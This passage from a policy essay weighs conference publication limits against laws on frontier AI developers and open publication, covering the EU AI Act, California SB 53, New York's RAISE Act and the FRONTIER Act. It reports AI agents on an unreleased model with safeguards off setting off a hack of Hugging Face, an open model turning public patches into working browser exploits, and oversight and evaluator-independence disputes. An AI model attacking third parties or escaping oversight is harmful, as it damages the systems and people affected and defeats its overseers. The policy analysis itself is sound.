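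In this reply to premise 3, the institute's staff accept that restricted authors can switch routes but predict that few will bother. I expect that to hold for an author whose only alternative is an obscure website. It is much less convincing for preprints, because authors can post a refused paper today to reach an audience and still seek career credit by submitting it to another conference next month. The staff themselves complained that authors make quick, minor changes to a rejected paper and send it to the next venue. They also pointed to dubious research from preprint servers and weak journals that had won wide media coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rejected work gets ignored. Their reply also does not answer premise 4, since a company that keeps a method secret can profit from selling the product without publishing a paper.

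They also wanted publishers to guard against bias by keeping a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. This would add to the problem, because malicious readers could use the list to identify papers that a venue had refused as dangerous.

"Black market" is a misleading name for what usually happens. A rejected paper can stay on a public archive in its original form, without the changes reviewers might have requested as a condition of acceptance.

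### Whether a partial rule is better than none

A supporter of restrictions can accept all four premises and still reject the sceptics' conclusion, because partial prevention is useful, just as locks are useful even though they don't stop every burglar. If a venue restriction prevents a tenth of the spread, it reduces the harm by a tenth.

The comparison with locks is weaker than it looks, because a burglar who meets a locked door may go home, while a method posted online is available to everybody. In the model, closing the venue delayed the spread by three days, and few defenders could do much about a general training method in that time. The restriction also takes up reviewers' time, denies careful academics credit that less careful ones keep, and may leave defenders unaware of a result that attackers find elsewhere. If legislators take a strict conference rule as a sign that the problem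 is under control, they may put off dealing with the faster routes.

The model supports the objection in one respect, since a venue restriction becomes more useful as other routes close. Closing the venue adds about three days to the average wait if preprints are open, about two weeks if preprints are closed, and about seven weeks if company releases are closed too. Starting with conferences is therefore the wrong order, but a government that had already restricted the faster routes would want to restrict conferences as well, because leaving them open would then be a serious gap.

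The objection is strongest for the narrow results that premise 1 doesn't cover. Suppose one university group, with no company involved, has found a flaw. If the combined rate for the group's own paper and preprint is 0.6 per month and the rediscovery rate is only 0.05, the average wait is about a month and a half. If the group agrees to hold back both the paper and the preprint, the average wait rises to 20 months, which is long enough to fix many flaws. The conference can't force the group to withhold the preprint, but it can promise to publish the paper later and credit the group then.

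## The case for placing the rules on commercial developers

A conference can offer a university group later credit for keeping a result private now, but it has nothing to offer a company that already keeps its results private and makes its money from them. People who worry about misuse and doubt that conferences can prevent it often conclude that the law should put duties on the companies that train and run the most capable models.

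Before anyone writes a paper about a powerful model, an organisation has to obtain a lot of computing power, train the model and give somebody access to it. A law can attach duties to any of these steps, whether or not a paper follows. The steps also involve far fewer people than publishing. Thousands of authors submit papers to NeurIPS each year, while only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and those companies have offices, bank accounts and reputations to lose. For now, outsiders depend heavily on what these companies choose to disclose, as a member of Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

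The case for placing the rules on commercial developers is stronger for controlling how results are used than for slowing their spread. In the invented example from the previous section, closing the company route alone would lengthen the average wait for a result from a month to about five and a half weeks. That delay is longer than the three days gained by closing the venue, but not by enough to matter much. The idea behind a dangerous method will probably get out, but a law can still govern who trains a large model with it, how they guard that model and what they let it do. If the method is dangerous only when used with a huge amount of computing power, those rules deal with most of the danger.

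### A method the company never publishes

Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example, whose machine-written exercises teach a model to spot software flaws, belongs to a company that earns $2 billion and spends $4 billion on AI development each year. The company does not write up this work. It trains a large model on the exercises and gives the model only to its own engineers, who use it to test the company's code and write the training programs for the next model.

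No conference will ever hear of this. A law that is meant to deal with it needs:

- A trigger other than publication, such as the computing power used in training, what the model can do, or how much the company earns.
- Coverage of internal use, because the company does not release the model either.
- Reports to an authority, since otherwise only the company knows that the model exists.
- Outside inspection, because a company that writes its own reports can leave out whatever it would rather not discuss.
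- Protection for staff who report breaches, since the engineers may be the only people who can tell that a report is false.
- Penalties that cost the company more than it gains by breaking the rule.
- Reach across borders, so that the company can't escape by training somewhere else and a foreign rival with the same method faces similar duties.

Each trigger has a weakness. Computing power is known before training starts and is fairly easy to check, but a threshold based on it misses methods that produce the same capability with a smaller training run. Capability is the most closely related to danger, but someone, usually the company, has to train and test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Revenue can be checked in the company's accounts, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Most of the laws and bills below combine computing power with a financial measure.

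### What the laws cover

The main bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. "Operations" in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Research | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
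| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Placing a model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Exempt | Mostly exempt | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Covers large training runs, but not papers | Yes, for large developers | Yes |
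| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Training above 10^26 operations, with extra duties by revenue and spending | Covers large training runs, but not papers | Yes | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, introduced in September 2026 | What the system can do | Prohibits the development itself | Yes, since development is illegal | Yes |
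| Anthropic's draft | Shown to congressional offices; Anthropic plans changes | Developing a frontier model | A judge could suspend development | A judge could suspend it | Yes |

None of the three enacted laws restricts publication of a training method.

The next table covers the other items on the list. It leaves out the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit dangerous systems instead of supervising them.

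| Law or bill | Reports to an authority | Outside inspection | Staff who report breaches | Penalties | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has crossed the threshold; serious incidents | The Commission can test models and demand documents | General EU whistleblower rules | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any company that places a model on the EU market |
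| California SB 53 | Summaries on internal use every three months; incidents within 15 days | Not required | Protects staff who handle safety risks | Up to $1 million per violation | No territorial limit in the text; only the state's attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California, but to a new state office | Not required | No special provision | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
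| FRONTIER Act | Summaries on internal use every three months; incidents within 72 hours | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed assessors for the largest | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Companies in US interstate or foreign commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Incidents; evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Registered evaluators, without licences | Yes | A judge could suspend a model | Federal law, overriding some state rules |

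### The company under European law

The EU AI Act has the highest penalties of the enacted laws, but it hardly applies to the company's secret model. Article 2 exempts systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts any research, testing or development on a model before the company sells it or puts it into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research and prototyping before they reach the market, which is close to how the company's engineers use the secret model when they build the next one.

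Testing the company's own code looks more like ordinary business. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the duties cover a very large internal model, particularly if the company used it in Europe. The Act would be unlikely to apply if the company ran the model only in the United States and sold nothing built on it.

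But if the company later trains a product on the exercises and sells it in the EU, it must test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation of its training methods and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Of the enacted laws, this one comes closest to covering the written method, because it lets an official ask how the company trained the model. The official must keep the answer confidential, which is sensible because publishing it would spread the method.

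The research exemptions protect universities from rules written for companies, and that purpose is hard to fault. Their drawback is that they depend on the stage of the work rather than who is doing it, so a company with a billion-dollar training budget gets the same exemption before release as a doctoral student.

### The company under California and New York law

California regulates training and internal use directly. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer with revenue above $500 million a year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Every three months, or on another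 reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

So the state would learn something about a model that the public has never heard of, which no conference rule could achieve. How much it would learn depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause that harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If the company's model finds a flaw and a person uses that flaw to attack a power grid, the model has not carried out the attack itself. The company could therefore honestly report that its tool poses little catastrophic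 risk as the law defines it.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. If a university posts a dangerous recipe, a company whose model repeats it is no longer creating a catastrophic risk under that definition. Someone who wants strict rules for companies therefore has some reason to care about what conferences accept.

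The incident rules are also narrow. Theft of the company's secret model would trigger a report only if it led to death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. It also counts help with developing a "cyber weapon" as a catastrophic risk if that help isn't publicly available, which fits the software exercises much better.

SB 53 does more to protect staff. The company may not retaliate against employees who work on safety risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, if they have reasonable cause to believe this. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and update them monthly. But an engineer who helped design the exercises, and whose job does not involve assessing or managing risk, is not a "covered employee"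 and has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 does not let the state stop the company from using the model. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.05% of the company's yearly revenue. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the California legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The weaker SB 53 became law the following year.

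New York's RAISE Act now resembles the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity" and said that the legislature had agreed to changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's main addition is a regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. The Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety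 and Education (RAISE)*, so it would not cover a company's secret work if all of it took place in California.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on inspection by requiring independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* called the bill's main distinguishing feature.

### Developers below the threshold

Critics rightly object that a small developer can do the same dangerous thing below any threshold. A revenue threshold also misses a company that spends heavily but sells nothing. Suppose that a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends half of it on one training run, uses the model only for its own research and never launches a product. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to give the state a plan or summaries of internal use, and the section on civil penalties mentions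 only large developers. The FRONTIER Act would also consider spending, but its "large" tier requires both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so the start-up would escape that tier too. Legislators could fix this by making spending alone enough to qualify a developer as large.

The compute threshold leaves a different gap. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold. The law therefore does not apply to a small team that uses only a little computing power to train a downloaded open-weight model further on the exercises, even if the finished model is as capable as the company's. In the Act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law.

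If methods keep getting more efficient, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will cover fewer and fewer of the dangerous models. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, presumably to protect small firms from officials who keep extending the law to more developers. If a more efficient training method made a 10^25 model dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to it.

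These gaps are more a reason to improve the thresholds than to drop them. A method usually becomes possible first for those with the most computing power, so a rule that covers the largest developers applies while only they can use it. The rule then gives authorities early warning, and they can prepare defences until the method needs little enough computing power for others to use it. That helps with the software exercises, where defenders can use the time to fix flaws, but much less with a method that needs little computing power and works on a small model from the first day.

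### Costs to universities and open models

Opponents also fear that rules for companies will end up binding academics, who have no compliance departments. The present thresholds make that unlikely, since a training run of 10^26 operations is far beyond university budgets. SB 53 also helps outside researchers in a small way. Giving them a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a full transparency report first. The law also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that would expand researchers' access to computing power, but the plan depends on the legislature funding it.

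Open-weight models are harder to regulate through their developers. The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Under SB 53, a company that puts a frontier model online for download is deploying it and owes the same report as a company that sells access. These duties require some paperwork before release but are of little use afterwards, because the developer cannot see or control what people do with their copies. The FRONTIER Act at least treats releasing a model's weights as a change that calls for a new risk assessment, so the assessment comes before a release that cannot be undone.

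These laws would barely affect a university lab that studies dangerous capabilities in small open models. A threshold low enough to cover the small team from the previous section would also affect the lab. Legislators have to choose between missing some dangerous developers and regulating many harmless ones, and so far they have chosen to miss some dangerous ones.

### Proposals that could stop the company

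The FRONTIER Act is the first proposal here under which the government could order the company to stop using its model internally. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. The order would also cover models that the company made by modifying the original, so the company couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning.

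With its revenue and spending over three years, the company in the example would also count as a "very large" developer. It would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, who could see its records and systems. At least every six months, the assessor would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, including for internal use. The bill is the closest match to the list above. Its main omission is protection for staff, as none of its nine sections deals with whistleblowers.

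Trahan and Obernolte originally wanted the federal law to replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold both chambers, but a Republican president can veto any AI legislation, and Lau, Frame and colleagues judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that its shape was still unclear.

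Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something much simpler. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In principle the Act covers the worked case completely, since the company would break the law during training, long before anyone used the model, but in practice this depends on the list of traits. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. A capability trigger invites this criticism because a list broad enough to catch a secret model before it becomes dangerous will probably describe some models people use every day. Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority. That version might still catch the company, whose engineers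 use the model to write training programs for its successor.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn, which Politico reported on 16 October, was more cautious about government power. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could halt one at all, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, and arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would also require developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, and would override state and local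 rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

Several people who want strong rules were angry about Anthropic's leaked draft bill, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the draft was weaker than some existing state laws, including on internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and was surprised that the government would not license evaluators. Without licences, he expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits. Bullock also gave the best reason for the draft's limits, which is that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse a power to shut it down quickly.

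Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz's follow-up, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as promising clearer language on what states could still regulate, such as standards for evaluators. In June, Anthropic's own *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had said that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Critics complain that the draft would have removed state rules without providing that strong federal law.

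### Who controls the inspector's report

If Congress passes one of these bills, an outside evaluator at the company could learn about the exercises and conclude that the model is dangerous. Someone would then have to decide how much of this the evaluator may publish.

The companies and their evaluators were already arguing about this in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord under which each company should have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

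Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly endorsed independent evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, that the companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would carry its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

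Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before have control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the talks, but it had also seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

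An earlier case is better evidence of how this works, because the evaluators described it themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups, investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's other feedback changed nothing important. They also said that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This may be more worrying than a contract clause, because an evaluator who softens a report to get invited back leaves no visible redaction.

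More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They have a strong case on conclusions, since an evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous should be free to say so even if the company disagrees. The companies have a reasonable case, and not only a commercial one, for keeping the details confidential, because publishing how the exercises work would spread the dangerous method. An evaluator who moved to a rival would also spread it, though less publicly, like any other employee who changes jobs.

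The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable way to divide control over an assessor's report. The assessor would send the full report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it before officials read it. The company would then publish a redacted version and explain the redactions. If a federal or participating state attorney general thought the company had removed too much, the department could read the original and decide. But the company would still choose and pay its assessor, so some of the pressure that METR and Redwood described would remain. A public body that assigned assessors to companies, or paid them from a common fund, would reduce that pressure further.

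### Companies in other countries

These rules work only if the company is somewhere the law applies. If a foreign company discovered the exercises, used them only internally and sold nothing in Europe or the United States, none of the enacted laws would reach it in practice. The EU AI Act comes closest to a worldwide rule because it binds any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and few large developers want to give up that market. But a company that only uses its model internally doesn't need that market, so the EU has the least influence over the most worrying case.

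American companies often argue that strict domestic rules would let foreign rivals overtake them. This argument has some force against a ban or a long suspension, but it is weak against reports and audits, which cost a company with billions in revenue little and do not stop it from doing anything. A domestic rule is also useful if it covers the most advanced developers, since they are the most likely to find a dangerous method first. But it can't prevent people abroad from finding the same method independently, which becomes more likely the longer the method stays useful.

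Governments that wanted wider coverage would have to agree on a common trigger, which they still lack. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations carries extra duties in Europe but falls below California's threshold. They would also need a way to exchange incident reports without leaking the methods in them, and inspectors whom each government trusted inside its own companies. The hardest task would be detecting a large training run that nobody declared. That is still easier than monitoring what every researcher posts online, because relatively few countries have enough specialised chips and electricity for the largest runs. Export controls on the chips are one way to keep that number small without an international agreement.

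## The case for open publication and stronger defences

Some researchers expect that other people would rediscover dangerous methods even under a good international agreement on inspecting AI companies. They would therefore publish most results and work on repairing whatever those results put at risk, because a repair keeps working however many people learn about the weakness. They add that secrecy hurts the people trying to prevent harm, since defenders can't fix and critics can't check a problem that nobody has described to them.

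Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for open publication and stronger defences in cryptography, the field in which she won the Turing Award. AI companies had just reported weaknesses in some encryption systems now in use. Goldwasser wants such findings disclosed carefully, especially when people need time to assess them and protect the systems at risk. But she opposes slowing down the research. She writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries.

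Goldwasser also argues that people can trust an encryption scheme only if it has survived serious attempts to break it. On this view, a pause would leave banks and governments relying on schemes that fewer experts had tested. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, but cryptography is a favourable case for it because cryptographers expect their algorithms to fail one day and prepare replacements. They can also check a finding quickly. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Anthropic showed its recent results to several cryptographers before publishing them.

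### What secrecy costs defenders

People who work with open-weight models complain, more practically, that defenders often can't use the best tools. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the "imbalance of model availability is hurting our ability to secure our software". In the hack that METR and Redwood later investigated, the attacking agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model with its safeguards off, while Hugging Face's defenders had no comparable model.

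The newsletter writer fdaudens reports in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability* that Hugging Face first asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the providers' safety filters misclassified the material as a request to carry out an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it could run without sending passwords or attack data to another company.

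Commercial developers could solve part of the problem by switching off the filters for defenders they have checked. But they would have to decide who counts as a defender, probably in the middle of an attack, and the defenders would still have to send sensitive data outside their organisations. This makes a fairly strong case for releasing capable open models, but it gives little reason to publish every method.

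Open models also help critics, because anyone can test one without signing a contract with its developer.

### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more

Advocates of openness often borrow arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish flaws after a short delay. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether those arguments also work for AI. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back was futile, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

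Shevlane and Dafoe's framework has many parts, but most of them answer four questions:

1. How much would publication add to what an attacker can do? It adds little if attackers don't read research or can't understand it, or if they would also need expensive equipment.
2. How likely is the attacker to get the result without the publication, by finding it alone or from another attacker?
3. Can defenders use the result? They gain nothing if they already knew it, or if nobody has the time and skill to work on a defence.
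4. Does a fix exist, and can it reach the people who need it? In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, building by building.

The first two questions together identify who gains most from a publication. These are the people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this group depends on what researchers release, since fewer people can use an idea than a finished model.

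The second question deliberately leaves out the argument that another group will soon publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to that argument by saying that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a conference, which can set a norm for thousands of authors, but it is less useful to a single group whose competitors will publish whatever it does.

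### A flaw that can be patched

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular program. Publishing the details would help many attackers, but they have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. The program's maker needs the same details to fix it. A patch often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches most users through automatic updates. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think publishing is usually reasonable once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

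Telling nobody about a flaw is worse than reporting it to the maker, because outsiders have longer to find it. In the invented example from the sceptics' case, outsiders rediscover a narrow flaw at a rate of 0.05 per month. If the researcher reports the flaw and the maker patches it in one month, the chance that somebody else finds it first is about 5%. If the researcher tells nobody and the flaw stays in place for two years, the chance rises to 70%.

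AI has probably raised the rate at which different people independently find the same software flaw. Under the common 90-day rule, finders give a maker up to 90 days to release a patch before they go public. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's view that this rule wrongly assumes the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw. This supports the claim that others will find a result anyway, but it also means makers have less time to release a patch than the rule allows.

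### A method that cannot be patched

Suppose researchers find a way to make any chatbot far better at persuading people. If the method is only a set of instructions, a fraudster can use it the day it is published. Some governments might have found it on their own, but most fraudsters would not have. Defenders would learn what to look for, but no software update can stop people from responding to a good argument.

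Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate this point with a case in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to exploit ordinary social life in the same way, because AI automates things that normally take a human, such as speaking and writing. This is their main reason for doubting that lessons from computer security carry over to AI.

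The usual defence proposed is software that detects AI-generated text or speech, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that it is enough. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect until they retrained it on many new examples. A voice detector might also have to listen in on private calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

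Publishing research that helps somebody make a dangerous virus is hard to justify when no treatment is in prospect, because defenders can do little with the published method. Some viruses, including HIV, have no vaccine. Publication might be justified if scientists could develop a treatment reasonably quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe give 1960s nuclear research as an extreme example of work that is of little use to defenders, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

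Delaying the spread of methods like these does defenders very little harm. In the earlier model, closing every route except rediscovery held a result back for five months on average. A delay that long would leave users at risk from an unpatched flaw, but it is nearly all benefit when the result concerns a virus that nobody can treat.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing harms security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of science, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing. They also expect that in some cases the defenders will be large technology companies with enough AI researchers to find the same insight themselves. That describes Facebook, but many defenders work at hospitals, small firms or volunteer software projects, and publication matters much more for them.

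Misuse has also changed since 2020. AI models have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which defenders can repair. This should strengthen the case for openness, provided that repairs arrive in time.

### The gap between fix and update

The most hopeful evidence comes from Mozilla, whose engineers used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search the code of its Firefox browser. A single Firefox release in April 2026 fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. The team wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. Once machines can cheaply find every flaw that a person could, the attacker's advantage shrinks.

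The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favours defenders if they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly.

Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a repair in its code before the updated browser reaches users. In October, the research group Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model worked backwards from the repairs to the flaws and built working attacks on all six versions tested, at about $1,000 each. No provider's safeguards stopped it. Anthropic had already shown that its own closed model could attack software this way, but anyone can download GLM 5.3.

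The attempt on Google's Chrome browser also cost about $100,000 in total, but it failed. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, and they make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. Their result does weaken the simple case for openness, because publishing a repair also reveals the flaw. Mozilla had described the repairs as routine improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), but the model still recognised them.

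The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. KIberblick reports that the model found it in every attempt, so keeping quiet about it would not have protected anyone for long. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release.

Advocates of openness can answer that the gap between publishing a repair and releasing the update should be shorter. Suppose a repair becomes public at a random moment between two releases, and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw. If releases come every two weeks, the attacker has on average just over five days to use the exploit before the update comes out. Weekly releases cut this to less than two days. Even with weekly releases, an attacker who needs only 12 hours, the fastest time in the experiment, would still have about three days.

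Firefox and Chrome both now update weekly. Mozilla has also gone back to withholding the tests that check a repair until the update is out, because a test can reveal how the flaw works (Antipov, 2026, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*). Mozilla plans to release repairs for different layers of the browser's protection at different times, so that an attacker who needs two flaws would learn about only one. Reports on fixed flaws stay restricted until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

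These measures all rely on short periods of secrecy, so advocates of openness who accept them can't claim that secrecy never works. They can better argue that secrecy should last only as long as the repair takes. Mozilla departed from its usual rule in May, when it opened a small sample of reports early to persuade other software projects to start searching their own code (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

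Browsers are also among the easiest products to update. KIberblick notes that Epoch's researchers worry more about phones and home routers, because updates for these often take weeks or months. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that, in the long run, organisations might use AI to find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for its maker. That could work for a bank, but a family with an old router would still depend on the manufacturer for fixes.

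Mozilla's success came from early access to a closed model, so it doesn't fully support the case for open models either. According to Antipov, Mozilla believes this access let it fix many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking skill by some months, and the UK's AI Security Institute sees this lag as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Developers of open models can also give defenders a smaller head start. Z.ai first gave GLM 5.3 to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and released the weights later that month.

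### Where the openness view stands on venues and developers

Advocates of openness agree with sceptics of venue rules that a refused paper usually reaches the public some other way. The sceptics often regard that spread as a harm conferences can't prevent, while advocates of openness think the refusal can itself do harm, because defenders read conference papers too. The advocates have no reason to object when a conference asks authors to warn a software maker before publishing, but they would object if it refused a paper on a general training method for which no patch will ever exist. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports them least in that second case.

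Supporters of open publication disagree with those who would regulate developers mainly about the release of models. An order under the FRONTIER Act that blocked the release of a model's weights could deprive defenders, such as those at Hugging Face, of the tool they relied on. Other parts of the bill, such as incident reports and outside audits, would give defenders more information, and Goldwasser says she welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and researchers.

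Better defences may need their own laws. A router manufacturer earns nothing from a model it stopped selling five years ago, so it has little reason to keep issuing security updates unless a government requires or pays for them.

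## How much important AI research passes through academic venues

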